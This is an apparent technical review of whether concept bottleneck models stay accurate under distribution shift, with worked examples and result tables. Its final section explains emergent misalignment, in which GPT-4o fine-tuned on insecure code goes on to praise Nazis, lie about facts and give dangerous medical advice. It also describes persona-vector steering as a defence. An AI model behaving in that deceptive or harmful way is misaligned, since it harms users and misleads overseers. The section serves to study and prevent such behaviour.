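This gives 0.21 for black wings. Only a twentieth of the photographs of black-winged birds show the forest path, and the other 19 species appear on different backgrounds.

The background still determines every concept label, because each background identifies a species and each species has fixed labels. An encoder could therefore predict black wings by memorising the 20 backgrounds that go with them. Detecting the wings themselves is probably a simpler rule, but the loss doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

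Sharing offers much less protection when there are few classes. In the webbed-feet example, water has a correlation of 0.8 with waterbirds, and of 0.72 with webbed feet if the feet and the background are otherwise unrelated. Using the water therefore helps an encoder almost as much as it helps a standard model.

### Proofs that cover a shift

Xie, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proved in *In-N-Out* that auxiliary information can help under a shift, at least for linear models. Their method first trains a model to predict this information, such as climate readings for a satellite image, and then predicts the answer from the features that model learned. On average, the method's error on the new data is no higher than that of a model trained without the auxiliary information, regardless of how the inputs are distributed.

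The proof assumes that the auxiliary information and the answer depend on the same few features of the input, and that the relationship between input and answer doesn't change. It also assumes unlimited examples of the auxiliary information from both distributions. Concept datasets rarely include labels from the new distribution, and Xie and colleagues found in their experiments that using examples from it was crucial.

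They also showed that auxiliary information can make generalisation worse if the model takes it as an input. Using it this way lowers error on familiar data, but the auxiliary readings may depend on conditions that the image doesn't show. If those conditions vary far more in a new region, small errors in the learned weights can cause large errors in the model's predictions.

Even features with a fixed link to the answer may not be enough for a model to generalise. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) proves that in linear classification, generalisation to new distributions is impossible without strong restrictions on the shift. Even with those restrictions, requiring the link to stay fixed is not sufficient, but adding a limit on information can help. For instance, if webbed feet determined the answer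 perfectly, a classifier could still give some weight to water and make no training errors. A limit on information favours a classifier that ignores the water. An ordinary CBM has no such limit, so it doesn't automatically gain this benefit.

### A theory of concept sets

The arguments so far assume that someone has already chosen the concepts. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024), in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, ask what makes a good set. Let $R_n$ be the expected error of a model trained on $n$ examples. A candidate $c$ is a useful addition to a set $C$ if, for some $N_0 \le N_1$,

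$$R_n(C \cup \{c\}) < R_n(C) \quad \text{for } n \ge N_0$$

$$R_n(C \cup \{c\}) < R_n(\text{no bottleneck}) \quad \text{for } n \le N_1$$

The first condition is expressiveness, meaning that the new concept adds useful information once there are enough examples. The second is model-aware inductive bias, meaning that the concepts make the task easier to learn from few examples. It is called "model-aware" because a concept that helps one kind of label predictor may not help another. The theory assumes that concepts people find useful will also help a machine-learning model. This assumption has to be tested for each task.

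Their first theorem concerns linear models built on a representation such as CLIP's. According to the theorem, a model should generalise better with a small concept set that still captures the true relationship between input and answer. The quantity $\varepsilon$ measures what the concepts miss. It is the squared length of the part of the true weight vector that lies outside the directions the concepts cover. If the true weights are $(3, 4)$ and the only concept lies along the first axis, $\varepsilon = 4^2 = 16$. A small concept set helps when there are few training examples. As the number of examples grows, $\varepsilon$ matters more, and a larger set or no concept bottleneck can do better.

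The exact formula in the theorem is unreliable because its proof uses a matrix identity that doesn't hold in general. For example, when there are two inputs, the true weights have length 1 and one concept captures them fully, a single noiseless example is enough to find the concept's weight exactly. The true error is then zero, but the formula gives 0.375.

A bottleneck also constrains a model less as the number of concepts grows. *VLG-CBM* (2024) proves that, with $k$ random concepts on a representation of $d$ dimensions, an upper bound on the error in reproducing any linear classifier is proportional to $1 - k/d$. The bound reaches zero at $k = d$, so the model can then copy even a classifier that relies entirely on the background.

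In their second theorem, on spurious correlations, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar represent a confounder, such as an indoor setting, as a direction $z$ in the representation. They show that the bias it causes is proportional to its overlap with the concept direction, $\langle c, z \rangle$. For a confounder at $(0, 1)$, the overlap is 0 with a concept at $(1, 0)$ and 0.6 with a concept at $(0.8, 0.6)$. The theorem therefore predicts robustness for a small set of concepts whose directions are nearly perpendicular to the confounders.

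Values along perpendicular directions can still be correlated, however. In the previous section's two-activation example, shape and background lie on perpendicular axes, but their covariance is 0.8 because most waterbirds appear over water. If the overlap is small, changing the background won't directly change the concept value, but the two can still be related in the training data.

Errors in recognising concepts reduce the benefit of a well-chosen list of concepts. If the noise in one concept value has as much variance as the concept itself, linear regression halves that concept's weight and distorts the weights of the others. A background concept could then gain influence because the bird's features are harder to detect.

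### Experiments on the theory

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar compared CBMs built on CLIP with a linear classifier that used CLIP's representation directly. GPT-4 proposed the concepts, and a filter kept those that were detectable and reduced the estimated error. As the first theorem predicts, the CBM did better on birds, food and textures with fewer than about 10 examples per class, and the direct classifier overtook it with more data.

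The robustness tests used MetaShift, a collection of photographs grouped by context. In one test, the models learned to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors. The CBM was more accurate, and its lead grew with the imbalance. In another, the models had to recognise animals or vehicles in unfamiliar contexts, such as horses in barns. The CBM was more accurate in all 12 comparisons, typically by more than 10 percentage points.

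The cat and dog result is better evidence for the invariance argument. The training set always contained 1,700 images, so the CBM's need for fewer examples can't easily explain why its lead grew. But the researchers had checked by hand that the concept list contained nothing about the environment, so the test combines the bottleneck with their knowledge of what would change. A fairer comparison would remove the indoor and outdoor directions from CLIP's representation before fitting the direct classifier.

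In another test, after training on 750 small CIFAR-10 images, the CBM classified 78.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly, against 70.4% for the direct classifier. Much of this gap could come from the shortage of training data rather than the shift from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, because the direct classifier fitted 512 inputs by ordinary linear regression. In Koh and colleagues' linear setting, its excess error would be about 2.2 times the noise variance, compared with 0.04 times for a regression on 30 concepts.

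Choi and colleagues' results show that the advantage doesn't hold on every dataset. On shifted MetaShift images, their three unadapted CBMs scored between 84% and 91%, against 80% for a linear classifier on CLIP. On shifted Waterbirds, the same three designs scored between 32% and 46%, against 54% for the linear classifier.

### What the evidence should show

If the invariance argument is right, a bottleneck should help most when its concepts describe the object and recur across many classes, and when a shift breaks the link between background and class. Koh and colleagues' TravelingBirds dataset meets these conditions. Each species has its own background in training, and the backgrounds are reassigned for testing. Bottleneck models made fewer errors on this dataset than the standard model.

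Learning concepts should bring no such gain when the shift makes the concepts harder to recognise, as noise or blur can. Every answer then depends on less reliable concept values, and a standard model may even do better if it can use other clues. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou's results on birds fit both predictions, since coop-CBM improved on the standard model when the background colours changed but not when the images were corrupted.

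To separate robustness from faster learning, researchers need to compare how far each model's accuracy falls on the shifted data, as well as its accuracy there. They should also measure concept accuracy on the shifted data. If concept accuracy drops when only the background changes, the encoder was using the background.

Supplying the true concept values can then show which part of the model failed. Doing this restored the plain CBM's lost accuracy on noisy bird photographs, which suggests that the errors came from the encoder. If accuracy stays low with the true values, as it does for the herons, the model needs a retrained label predictor or a better list of concepts.

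## Are concept bottleneck models more accurate when the data shift?

TravelingBirds, a dataset that Koh and colleagues built to test bottlenecks against misleading backgrounds, provides the best-known evidence that concept bottleneck models are more accurate when the data shift. Koh and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture of a place. In training, each of the 200 species always appears in its own randomly chosen kind of place, whereas Waterbirds has a few training images that break the pattern. Koh and colleagues shuffled the pairing for the test images, so the black-billed cuckoo appears on forest paths in training and in coffee shops at test time.

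The table gives the percentage of birds that each model misclassified.

| Model | Ordinary photographs | TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5 | 62.7 |
| Joint CBM | 19.9 | 48.2 |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3 | 49.6 |
| Independent CBM | 24.0 | 48.2 |

The bottleneck models were less accurate than the standard model on ordinary photographs but 13 to 14.5 percentage points more accurate on TravelingBirds, where the backgrounds had changed. That lead is far larger than the variation between training runs. Joint training, which lets the loss on the species adjust the encoder, beat independent training by about 4 points on ordinary photographs but tied with it on TravelingBirds.

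The models also differ in their training labels. All three CBMs learned from 112 attribute labels, while the standard model learned from species names alone. The multitask model could separate the effect of these labels from that of the bottleneck, because it learns from the same attributes without having to predict through them. But Koh and colleagues dropped it after the comparison on ordinary photographs because it doesn't support concept correction, so it is missing from their TravelingBirds results. The coop-CBM tests don't include it either. A multitask model's final layer can still use the background directly, which is some reason to expect a bottleneck to do better, but these results can't show by how much.

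Koh and colleagues call the TravelingBirds test a "toy experiment" and don't expect "an arbitrary set of concepts" to give the same benefit. The test favours concept bottleneck models because every concept describes the bird and only the background changes.

### Medical images with a reversed confound

Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) did include a control with concept labels in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*. They built ten two-class datasets, five of chest x-rays and five of skin lesion images. Each has a deliberate confound, a factor that correlates with the answer in training but has no medical link to it. In one dataset, all the positive training x-rays come from patients of one sex and all the negative ones from the other, and the test images reverse this.

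The other x-ray confounds are age, race, whether the patient was standing or lying down, and which of two collections the image came from. For skin lesions, they are sex, age, skin colour, the lesion's place on the body, and the hospital. The two classes are equally common in the test images, so guessing scores 50%. A model that relies entirely on the confound scores close to zero.

Yang and colleagues built their bottleneck model, KnoBo, in three steps:

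1. GPT-4 read passages from medical papers in the PubMed database and proposed 150 concepts, phrased as questions such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?"
2. A second language model read clinical reports from a separate collection of 377,110 x-rays and judged which concepts each report implied. These judgements served as labels for training one small classifier per concept. The skin images had no reports, so GPT-4V, a model that can describe pictures, wrote captions for 56,590 of them.
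3. A linear label predictor learned from the confounded dataset, with an extra loss term that pulled each weight towards the sign a language model expected.

For a weight $w$ with expected sign $s$, either $+1$ or $-1$, the extra term is $\lvert \tanh(w) - s \rvert$, averaged over all the weights. The function $\tanh$ maps any number to a value between $-1$ and $1$. If a concept should count in favour of a diagnosis, $s$ is $+1$, so a weight of $2$ gives $0.04$ and a weight of $-2$ gives $1.96$.

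The concept classifiers never train on the confounded images, so the classifier for ground-glass opacity can't learn that all the positive patients in a dataset are men. Only the label predictor can learn the confound, by giving weight to concepts that happen to differ between men and women.

The control is called language-shaped learning, or LSL. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary network on the data used to train KnoBo's concept classifiers, then fitted a linear layer on top. LSL therefore learns from the concepts but has no bottleneck. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over the five datasets of each type.

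| Model | X-rays, same confound | X-rays, reversed | Skin, same confound | Skin, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned vision transformer | 96.7 | 17.0 | 95.6 | 47.6 |
| Linear classifier on frozen features | 95.2 | 30.7 | 91.9 | 52.1 |
| LSL | 86.9 | 55.1 | 88.9 | 59.1 |
| Post-hoc CBM with side channel | 95.2 | 30.6 | 92.2 | 52.0 |
| LaBo | 93.5 | 34.8 | 89.9 | 51.4 |
| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 86.0 | 71.9 |

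(The paper's own summary gives KnoBo 70.5% in the last column, but its five results average 71.9%.)

KnoBo beat the fine-tuned transformer by almost 42 points on reversed x-rays, but it beat LSL by less than 4. Most of the improvement on x-rays therefore seems to come from learning about the concepts, with or without a bottleneck. When the confound was age, LSL did better than KnoBo, at 53.8% against 38.8%.

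On skin lesions, KnoBo scored almost 13 points higher than LSL, but most of that gap comes from one dataset, in which the hospital was the confound and KnoBo scored 77.5% to LSL's 27.9%. Over the other four skin datasets, they averaged 70.5% and 66.9%. Among the x-ray datasets, the bottleneck also helped most when the confound was the source of the image (52.3% against 31.8%). Images from different sources may differ in many small ways that an unrestricted network can detect and that no medical concept describes.

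The other two bottleneck models show that a bottleneck alone gives little protection. The post-hoc CBM used KnoBo's list of concepts, scored by a medical version of CLIP, and had a side channel. It did no better than the linear classifier. This resembles leakage poisoning, because the side channel lets the confound affect predictions without passing through the concepts. LaBo selected its concepts separately for each dataset using the confounded training images, and Yang and colleagues suspect this biased the selection.

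KnoBo is less easily misled than the other models, but it isn't reliable. On three of the five x-ray datasets, it scored between 38.8% and 52.3% after the reversal, no better than guessing. It also loses some accuracy when the data don't shift. On five skin datasets without a deliberate confound, it averaged 78.1%, compared with 84.3% for the fine-tuned transformer. On five x-ray datasets without a deliberate confound, it averaged 73.1%, close to the linear classifier's 73.8% and well above LSL's 67.0%. This lead over LSL is a stronger reason to prefer KnoBo on x-rays than its small lead after the reversal.

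The medical papers contributed less than the title suggests. When GPT-4 proposed concepts without any documents, the average of the scores before and after the reversal fell from 74.3% to 72.9% on x-rays and barely changed on skin lesions. The trained concept classifiers mattered more. Replacing them with CLIP scores lowered the overall average, which also includes datasets without a confound, from 73.7% to 69.9% on x-rays and from 78.2% to 73.4% on skin lesions.

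### Bottlenecks on pretrained models

Choi and colleagues compared three kinds of CBM with a linear classifier on the same pretrained backbone. None of these models used human concept labels, so extra annotation can't explain the differences. One of their datasets, Camelyon17, has a natural shift because its tissue images come from different hospitals. The linear classifier's accuracy rose from 92.1% on the original images to 93.7% on the shifted ones. One CBM gained 0.6 points, and the other two lost 2.0 and 2.4 points.

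Noise, blur and similar corruption of CIFAR-10's small photographs reduced the linear classifier's accuracy by 9.2 points and the three CBMs' accuracy by 9.9, 6.5 and 14.0 points. The CBM with the smallest drop had learned its concept directions by maximising accuracy, so it is the weakest evidence for concepts that people choose. The linear classifier may also be a poor baseline. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the same CBM was 17 points more accurate than the linear classifier before any shift. Since this kind of CBM is equivalent to a single linear classifier, such a large gap suggests that the baseline could have been much more accurate with better training.

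Choi and colleagues' adaptation method, CONDA, processes the test images in batches. Because the images have no labels, CONDA uses two predictors that don't rely on the bottleneck. One is the linear classifier, and the other is zero-shot prediction, in which the pretrained model matches each image to the class names. CONDA treats the more confident prediction as the true label.

It then makes three changes. It moves the concept directions so that concept values look as they did in training, refits the label predictor, and adds some new concepts. For the first change, CONDA needs the average and covariance of the concept values for each class in training. It measures how far an image's values lie from its own class, $D_{\text{own}}$, and on average from the others, $D_{\text{other}}$, and minimises

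$$\log \frac{D_{\text{own}}}{D_{\text{other}}}$$

plus a penalty for moving the directions too far. Suppose a single concept averages 2 for waterbirds and $-2$ for landbirds, with a variance of 1 in both. A test image with the borrowed label "waterbird" has a value of 1. Its squared distances are 1 and 9, so the loss is $\log(1/9) = -2.2$. Turning the concept direction so that the value becomes 1.5 changes the distances to 0.25 and 12.25 and lowers the loss to $-3.9$.

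The table gives accuracy on the shifted data, averaged over the classes. For each CBM, the figures are before and after adaptation.

| Shift | Zero-shot | Linear classifier | Post-hoc CBM | CBM with learned concepts | Label-free CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 61.1 | 54.1 | 32.0 → 60.7 | 45.0 → 61.1 | 46.2 → 62.7 |
| MetaShift | 94.7 | 80.4 | 84.5 → 93.7 | 90.5 → 93.8 | 83.7 → 93.9 |
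| Tissue, new hospital | 84.6 | 93.7 | 89.7 → 91.2 | 95.0 → 92.5 | 91.8 → 93.2 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 66.7 | 84.1 | 82.6 → 84.4 | 89.8 → 85.1 | 81.2 → 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 51.9 | 55.3 | 51.5 → 53.9 | 72.3 → 70.8 | 52.2 → 54.8 |

Adaptation raised accuracy in 12 of the 15 cases, by up to almost 29 points. In all 12, the CBM before adaptation was less accurate than the better of the two predictors that supply the labels. In the other three cases, where accuracy fell, it was more accurate than both. The adapted CBM mostly learns to reproduce the outputs of predictors that don't use the bottleneck, so the added robustness comes from the pretrained model rather than the concepts.

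Adaptation can also change what the concepts mean. It moves the concept directions but keeps their names, so a value labelled "beak" may track beaks less closely. The new concepts have no names at first, so Choi and colleagues caption them automatically.

### A blue jay with a yellow crown

TravelingBirds changes only the background, so a network could do well on it by recognising the species from the bird's body and outputting the attributes that go with that species, without detecting any of them. The encoders got about 7% of the concept values wrong on TravelingBirds, compared with about 3% on ordinary photographs, but even a low error rate doesn't prove that they detected the attributes.

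*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tests whether concept encoders detect the attributes they are meant to detect. It contains 38,400 realistic generated images of birds, each bird with one attribute its species doesn't normally have, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

An image generator asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two images together from the same random noise, one of a blue jay with a yellow crown and one of any bird with a yellow crown. The generator removes noise step by step. At each step, the researchers averaged the noise predictions for the two images where they were similar and left them unchanged where they differed. They reduced this averaging as the images took shape. This process transfers the yellow crown from the second image to the first, and the second image is then discarded.

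They started with 33 species that the generator draws reliably and 45 attributes that an automatic checker recognises reliably, which gives 1,485 pairings. For each pairing, they generated 500 images and kept the best 50. Automatic and human checks left 768 pairings with 32 different attributes. The CBM results cover the 17 of these attributes that are among the 112 concepts bird CBMs usually learn.

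The table gives percentages. The first column shows how often a model detected the new attribute, and the second shows how often it correctly marked the old one as absent. The last column shows accuracy for the same 17 attributes on ordinary photographs.

| Model | New attribute detected | Old attribute marked absent | Average of the two | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 40.8 | 51.6 | 46 | 95.9 |
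| Joint CBM | 34.3 | 54.0 | 44 | 96.1 |
| Independent CBM, labels for each image | 32.8 | 73.6 | 53 | 81.6 |
| Separate network for each concept | 0.4 | 100 | 50 | 78.3 |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7 | 87.2 | 66 | 77.9 |
| People | 94.0 | 96.8 | 95 | 79.4 |

Bader and colleagues stress that every CBM detected the new attribute less often than random guessing, which would score 50%. That comparison is harsh, because a model that rarely predicts "present" will miss many attributes whether or not its predictions depend on them. The separate networks, an extreme case, predicted "absent" almost every time. The average of the two columns is fairer, because a model that always gives the same answer scores 50. On that average, the concept embedding model did clearly better than guessing, while the two ordinary CBMs did slightly worse.

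A tendency to answer "absent" cannot by itself explain an average below 50. A model that only recalled the blue jay's usual attributes would miss the yellow crown and report a blue one, scoring zero in both columns. The ordinary CBMs reported the missing attribute about half the time, so they seem to rely partly on recall. In one of the paper's examples, a CBM gave a blue jay with a yellow crown exactly the attributes that blue jays have in the training data.

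Giving every bird of a species the same labels makes this more likely. Training on labels for individual photographs raised the average from 46 to 53, but those labels are noisy. For the 17 attributes, they matched the species' label only 57.5% of the time, whereas human checks confirmed 98.9% of the labels in the new dataset.

Larger pretrained models have the same difficulty to a lesser degree. Bader and colleagues asked CLIP and similar models to choose among the possible values of an attribute, such as all the crown colours. The models picked the new value 39% to 47% of the time, compared with 9% for random guessing and 92% for people. They also picked the old value two to three times as often as random guessing would. CBMs that get their concept values from CLIP are likely to have the same weakness.

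Some of the drop in accuracy may come from using generated images, because the baseline is real photographs rather than generated images of unaltered birds. People had no trouble with the generated images, though.

These tests score the concepts, not the species. A model that ignores the yellow crown and answers "blue jay" has arguably named the right bird. Recalling a species' usual attributes can therefore keep the final answer stable while making the explanation wrong. This happens with unusual birds, whose explanations a person would most want to read.

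### Deleting the background concepts

If a CBM relies on "sea" to recognise waterbirds, a user can edit the model by setting the weight of "sea" to zero. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) had six people remove the concepts they considered misleading from a post-hoc CBM and from PIP-Net. PIP-Net's concepts are groups of similar image patches instead of words. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

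| Treatment | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 84.5 | 71.9 | 52.4 |
| Removal | 13.9 | 73.9 | 74.4 | 55.0 |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 33.2 | 84.4 | 72.5 | 53.3 |
| Removal and CBDebug | 51.9 | 89.3 | 79.4 | 57.3 |

Removal alone made the post-hoc CBM worse. Enouen and Galhotra suggest this is because it used only 10 to 30 concepts, so few were left to predict from. PIP-Net used 100 to 200, and removal helped it slightly.

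Ordinary retraining lets a model replace the concepts that users have removed, but shortcuts still improve its accuracy on the training data. After users removed concepts such as "beach", "sea" and "harbor", the retrained post-hoc CBM began to use "water" to identify waterbirds and "bamboo" to identify landbirds.

CBDebug, their own method, also changes the training data. It uses the values of the removed concepts to estimate which images follow the misleading pattern. A classifier learns to tell the real pairs of concept values and answers from pairs in which the answers have been shuffled. If $\eta$ is the probability it gives to "shuffled", the image gets the weight

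$$u = \frac{\eta}{1 - \eta}$$

Suppose half the birds are waterbirds and 90% of all birds appear on the matching background. Waterbirds on land make up 5% of the real pairs but 25% of the shuffled pairs, in which bird and background are unrelated. A perfect classifier then gives these images $\eta = 0.25/(0.25 + 0.05)$, so each gets a weight of 5. Waterbirds over water make up 45% of the real pairs and 25% of the shuffled pairs, so their weight is 0.56. After weighting, the four combinations of bird and background count equally. CBDebug also blends pictures of the unwanted concepts into some training images, mostly those that follow the pattern.

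This does much of what group labels would do, but a person only has to read a list of concepts. Most of the benefit for the post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds came from the weights, since the model reached 55.6% with them but without the blended images. The same weights could be used to train a standard model, so the bottleneck's main role in this method is to reveal the shortcut and estimate where it occurs. The results also varied a lot across the six sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points for CBDebug's 51.9%.

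A language model could replace the six people. Using the model's choices, CBDebug reached 58.3% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds. On celebrity faces, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* repeats the Waterbirds edit with CBMs that use about ten concepts per class. The table gives the linear model's accuracy in percent for each combination of bird and background.

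| Linear CBM | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 61.2 | 22.1 | 99.7 | 88.3 |
| Background weights set to zero | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Retrained on bird concepts only | 74.5 | 35.2 | 99.6 | 77.3 |
| Retrained on background concepts only | 50.1 | 14.6 | 99.6 | 86.9 |

Retraining on bird concepts helped both of the difficult groups but lowered accuracy on waterbirds over water by 11 points. The scores reported for deletion without retraining don't fit the paper's description of the result as a trivial predictor. A model that always answered "landbird" would get every landbird right and every waterbird wrong. The reported scores of 0, 0, 100 and 100 instead fit a model that classifies purely by background, which even the model trained on background concepts alone didn't do. The row may contain an error,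 so the exact figures are uncertain.

The non-linear model from the same paper, which applies a curve to each concept instead of a fixed weight and adds up the results, failed in a more understandable way. Without its background concepts, it called most birds landbirds. It recognised 97.7% of the landbirds on water but only 36.1% of the waterbirds on water and 11.7% of those on land. Deleting concepts removes their contribution to the score, so most images can end up on the same side of the threshold unless someone resets it.

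Concept scores may still depend on the background even when every concept name describes the bird. After retraining on concepts such as "hooked seabird beak" and "duck-like body", the two models still recognised only 35% and 41% of the waterbirds on land. CLIP supplies the concept scores, and it may well score "hooked seabird beak" higher when there is sea in the picture.

The researchers also tried deleting misleading concepts on MetaShift. In one test, most of the training photographs of beds also contain cats, while the test photographs contain dogs. The linear CBM recognised 78% of the beds in the test photographs before the deletion and none after it. The non-linear model's share fell from 87% to 82%. Across six such shifts and both models, deletion improved overall accuracy only once, by 0.4 points.

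These results conflict with those of Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, who reported success with setting weights to zero. Deleting a concept is probably safest when the model has many others to use, but it always changes the model enough to require a new test on every group.

### A hidden problem in Pong

A bottleneck can also expose a shortcut before the data change. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, put bottlenecks into programs that learn to play video games by trial and error. These programs, called SCoBots, have several concept layers in a row. The concepts include properties of single objects, such as the positions of the ball and a paddle in Pong, and relations between objects, such as the distance between the ball and the paddle.

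Delfosse and colleagues report that these programs performed competitively and revealed a previously unknown misalignment in Pong, meaning that the learned behaviour differed from what its designers intended. They then corrected it. Like the edits to the bird models, this is evidence that readable concepts help people find and fix a problem, but not that a bottleneck prevents one.

### Comparisons under shift

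In the table below, "same as the CBM" means that the baseline had access to the same concept information as the CBM it was compared with.

| Study | Type of shift | Baseline | Did the baseline have concept labels? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | Each bird species moves to a new background | Standard model | No | CBMs misclassified 48–50% of birds, the baseline 63% |
| Yang and colleagues | Confound reversed in x-rays | Fine-tuned transformer | No | KnoBo 58.8% correct, baseline 17.0% |
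| Yang and colleagues | Confound reversed in x-rays | LSL | Same as the CBM | KnoBo 58.8%, baseline 55.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | Confound reversed in skin images | LSL | Same as the CBM | KnoBo 71.9%, baseline 59.1%, mostly due to one dataset |
| Choi and colleagues | New backgrounds in Waterbirds | Linear classifier | No human labels in either | CBMs 32–46% before adaptation, baseline 54% |
| Choi and colleagues | New contexts in MetaShift | Linear classifier | No human labels in either | CBMs 84–91% before adaptation, baseline 80% |
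| Choi and colleagues | Tissue from a new hospital | Linear classifier | No human labels in either | CBMs 90–95% before adaptation, baseline 94% |
| Bader and colleagues | One attribute of a bird replaced | People | Not applicable | Best CBM detected 45.7% of the new attributes, people 94.0% |
| Enouen and Galhotra | Rare bird and background pairs in Waterbirds | Same post-hoc CBM, unedited | Same as the CBM | Worst group went from 25.8% to 13.9% with removal and 51.9% with CBDebug |
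| *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* | Unfamiliar bird and background pairs in Waterbirds | Same linear CBM, unedited | Same as the CBM | Waterbirds on land went from 22% to 35% after retraining on bird concepts |

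## Can concept directions control what a language model learns from fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning means training a language model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to teach it one task. Sometimes the model learns much more than the task, an effect that Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 and called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*, the fine-tuned models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

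A model can lower its loss on the training data by learning a narrow lesson, to write flawed code when asked for code, or a broad one, to act like an assistant that wishes its users harm. Similarly, a classifier can identify most waterbirds from either the bird or the water behind it. The training examples don't separate the two lessons because none shows a helpful answer to a question about something other than code.

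A control experiment suggests that the model learns from what the code implies about the assistant. Betley and colleagues kept the flawed answers but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The resulting models behaved normally on general questions.

It is less clear why models learn the broad lesson rather than the narrow one. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2026) cites a finding that general misalignment requires smaller weight changes than narrow misalignment and is more stable once learned. If so, ordinary training will tend to produce general misalignment first, and preventing it requires some extra pressure during training. Concept directions are one way to apply it.

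### Computing a persona vector

A persona vector is a concept direction for a character trait, such as "evil", sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. Kaczér and colleagues describe how to compute the vector for "evil":

1. Give the model a set of questions twice, once with an instruction to be evil and once with an instruction to be helpful.
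2. Have another language model judge the answers, and keep only the questions where both instructions worked.
3. Record the activations at one layer while the model produces each answer, and average them over the words of the answer.
4. Subtract the average for the helpful answers from the average for the evil ones.

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{evil}} - \bar{h}_{\text{helpful}}$$

If the activations average $(4, 1, 2)$ over the evil answers and $(1, 1, 3)$ over the helpful ones, the persona vector is the difference, $(3, 0, -1)$. Both sets answer the same questions, so differences in topic largely cancel out, just as comparing water and land backgrounds only among birds of the same kind removes differences between kinds of bird. Anything else that the two instructions change, such as tone or length, can still affect the vector.

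A researcher can subtract the vector while the finished model is answering, which suppresses the trait for as long as the subtraction continues. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. After training, the researcher stops adding it. Pushing a model towards evil in order to keep it from becoming evil sounds perverse, but the arithmetic is simple.

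### Why adding the trait keeps it out of the weights

Let $t$ be how strongly the model's own weights express the trait. It starts at 0, and suppose the bad training data fit best when the total is 3. With steering of strength $\alpha$, the loss is

$$L = (t + \alpha - 3)^2$$

Training changes $t$ until the loss is zero. The initial push on $t$, which is the negative of the loss's slope, is $2(3 - \alpha)$.

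| Steering strength | Loss at the start | Push on the trait at the start | Trait left after training, without the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 | −2 |
| 7 | 16 | −8 | −4 |

Without steering during fine-tuning, the model's weights must change to produce the whole trait, and the trait remains after training. At a steering strength of 3, the vector produces the whole trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model then does not need to shift along the vector's direction to fit the data. At higher strengths, the vector adds too much, and training pushes the weights away from the trait.

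*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in real models by measuring whether training pushed the activations towards the persona vector or away from it. Ordinary training on "evil" examples pushed them towards it. Preventative steering reversed the push for all six traits tested on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and for "evil" on three other models. The paper also found that steering can raise the loss at the strengths where it protects the model, as the last row of the table predicts.

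The simple account is still incomplete. When Grant and colleagues forced the push to point one way or the other, the model acquired more or less of the trait, as expected. But when they removed that part of the training signal, steering still protected the model, though less well, so it must also work in some other way.

### How well it works and what it costs

Grant and colleagues compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting, a similar method in which a researcher adds a written instruction, such as "You are an evil, malicious assistant", to the training examples and leaves it out after training. They had a language model score 200 answers from each model for "evil" on a scale from 0 to 100.

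One experiment tested whether the defences also blocked harmless learning, using a version of the data in which every evil answer was in capital letters. An ideal defence would let the model learn to write in capitals without learning to give evil answers.

| Measure | No defence | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil score after moderately evil data | 34.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
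| Evil score after intensely evil data | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Evil score after evil data in capitals | 91.9 | 37.5 | 31.5 |
| Capital letters in the answers | 99.4% | 50.8% | 54.8% |

Both methods greatly reduced the trait, but they also removed nearly half of the harmless habit of using capitals. Stronger settings stopped the trait almost completely but also blocked the capitals. The methods' similar scores mean little, because Grant and colleagues chose the strengths so that both would reduce the use of capitals by about the same amount.

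Their controls show that the vector's direction matters. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, and a vector for sycophancy left 95%. When the model was already evil before the defended training began, steering lowered the evil score by 61.0 points and inoculation prompting lowered it by 0.7, compared with undefended training on more of the same data. In the simple example, this corresponds to starting at $t = 3$ with a vector strong enough to push $t$ back down.

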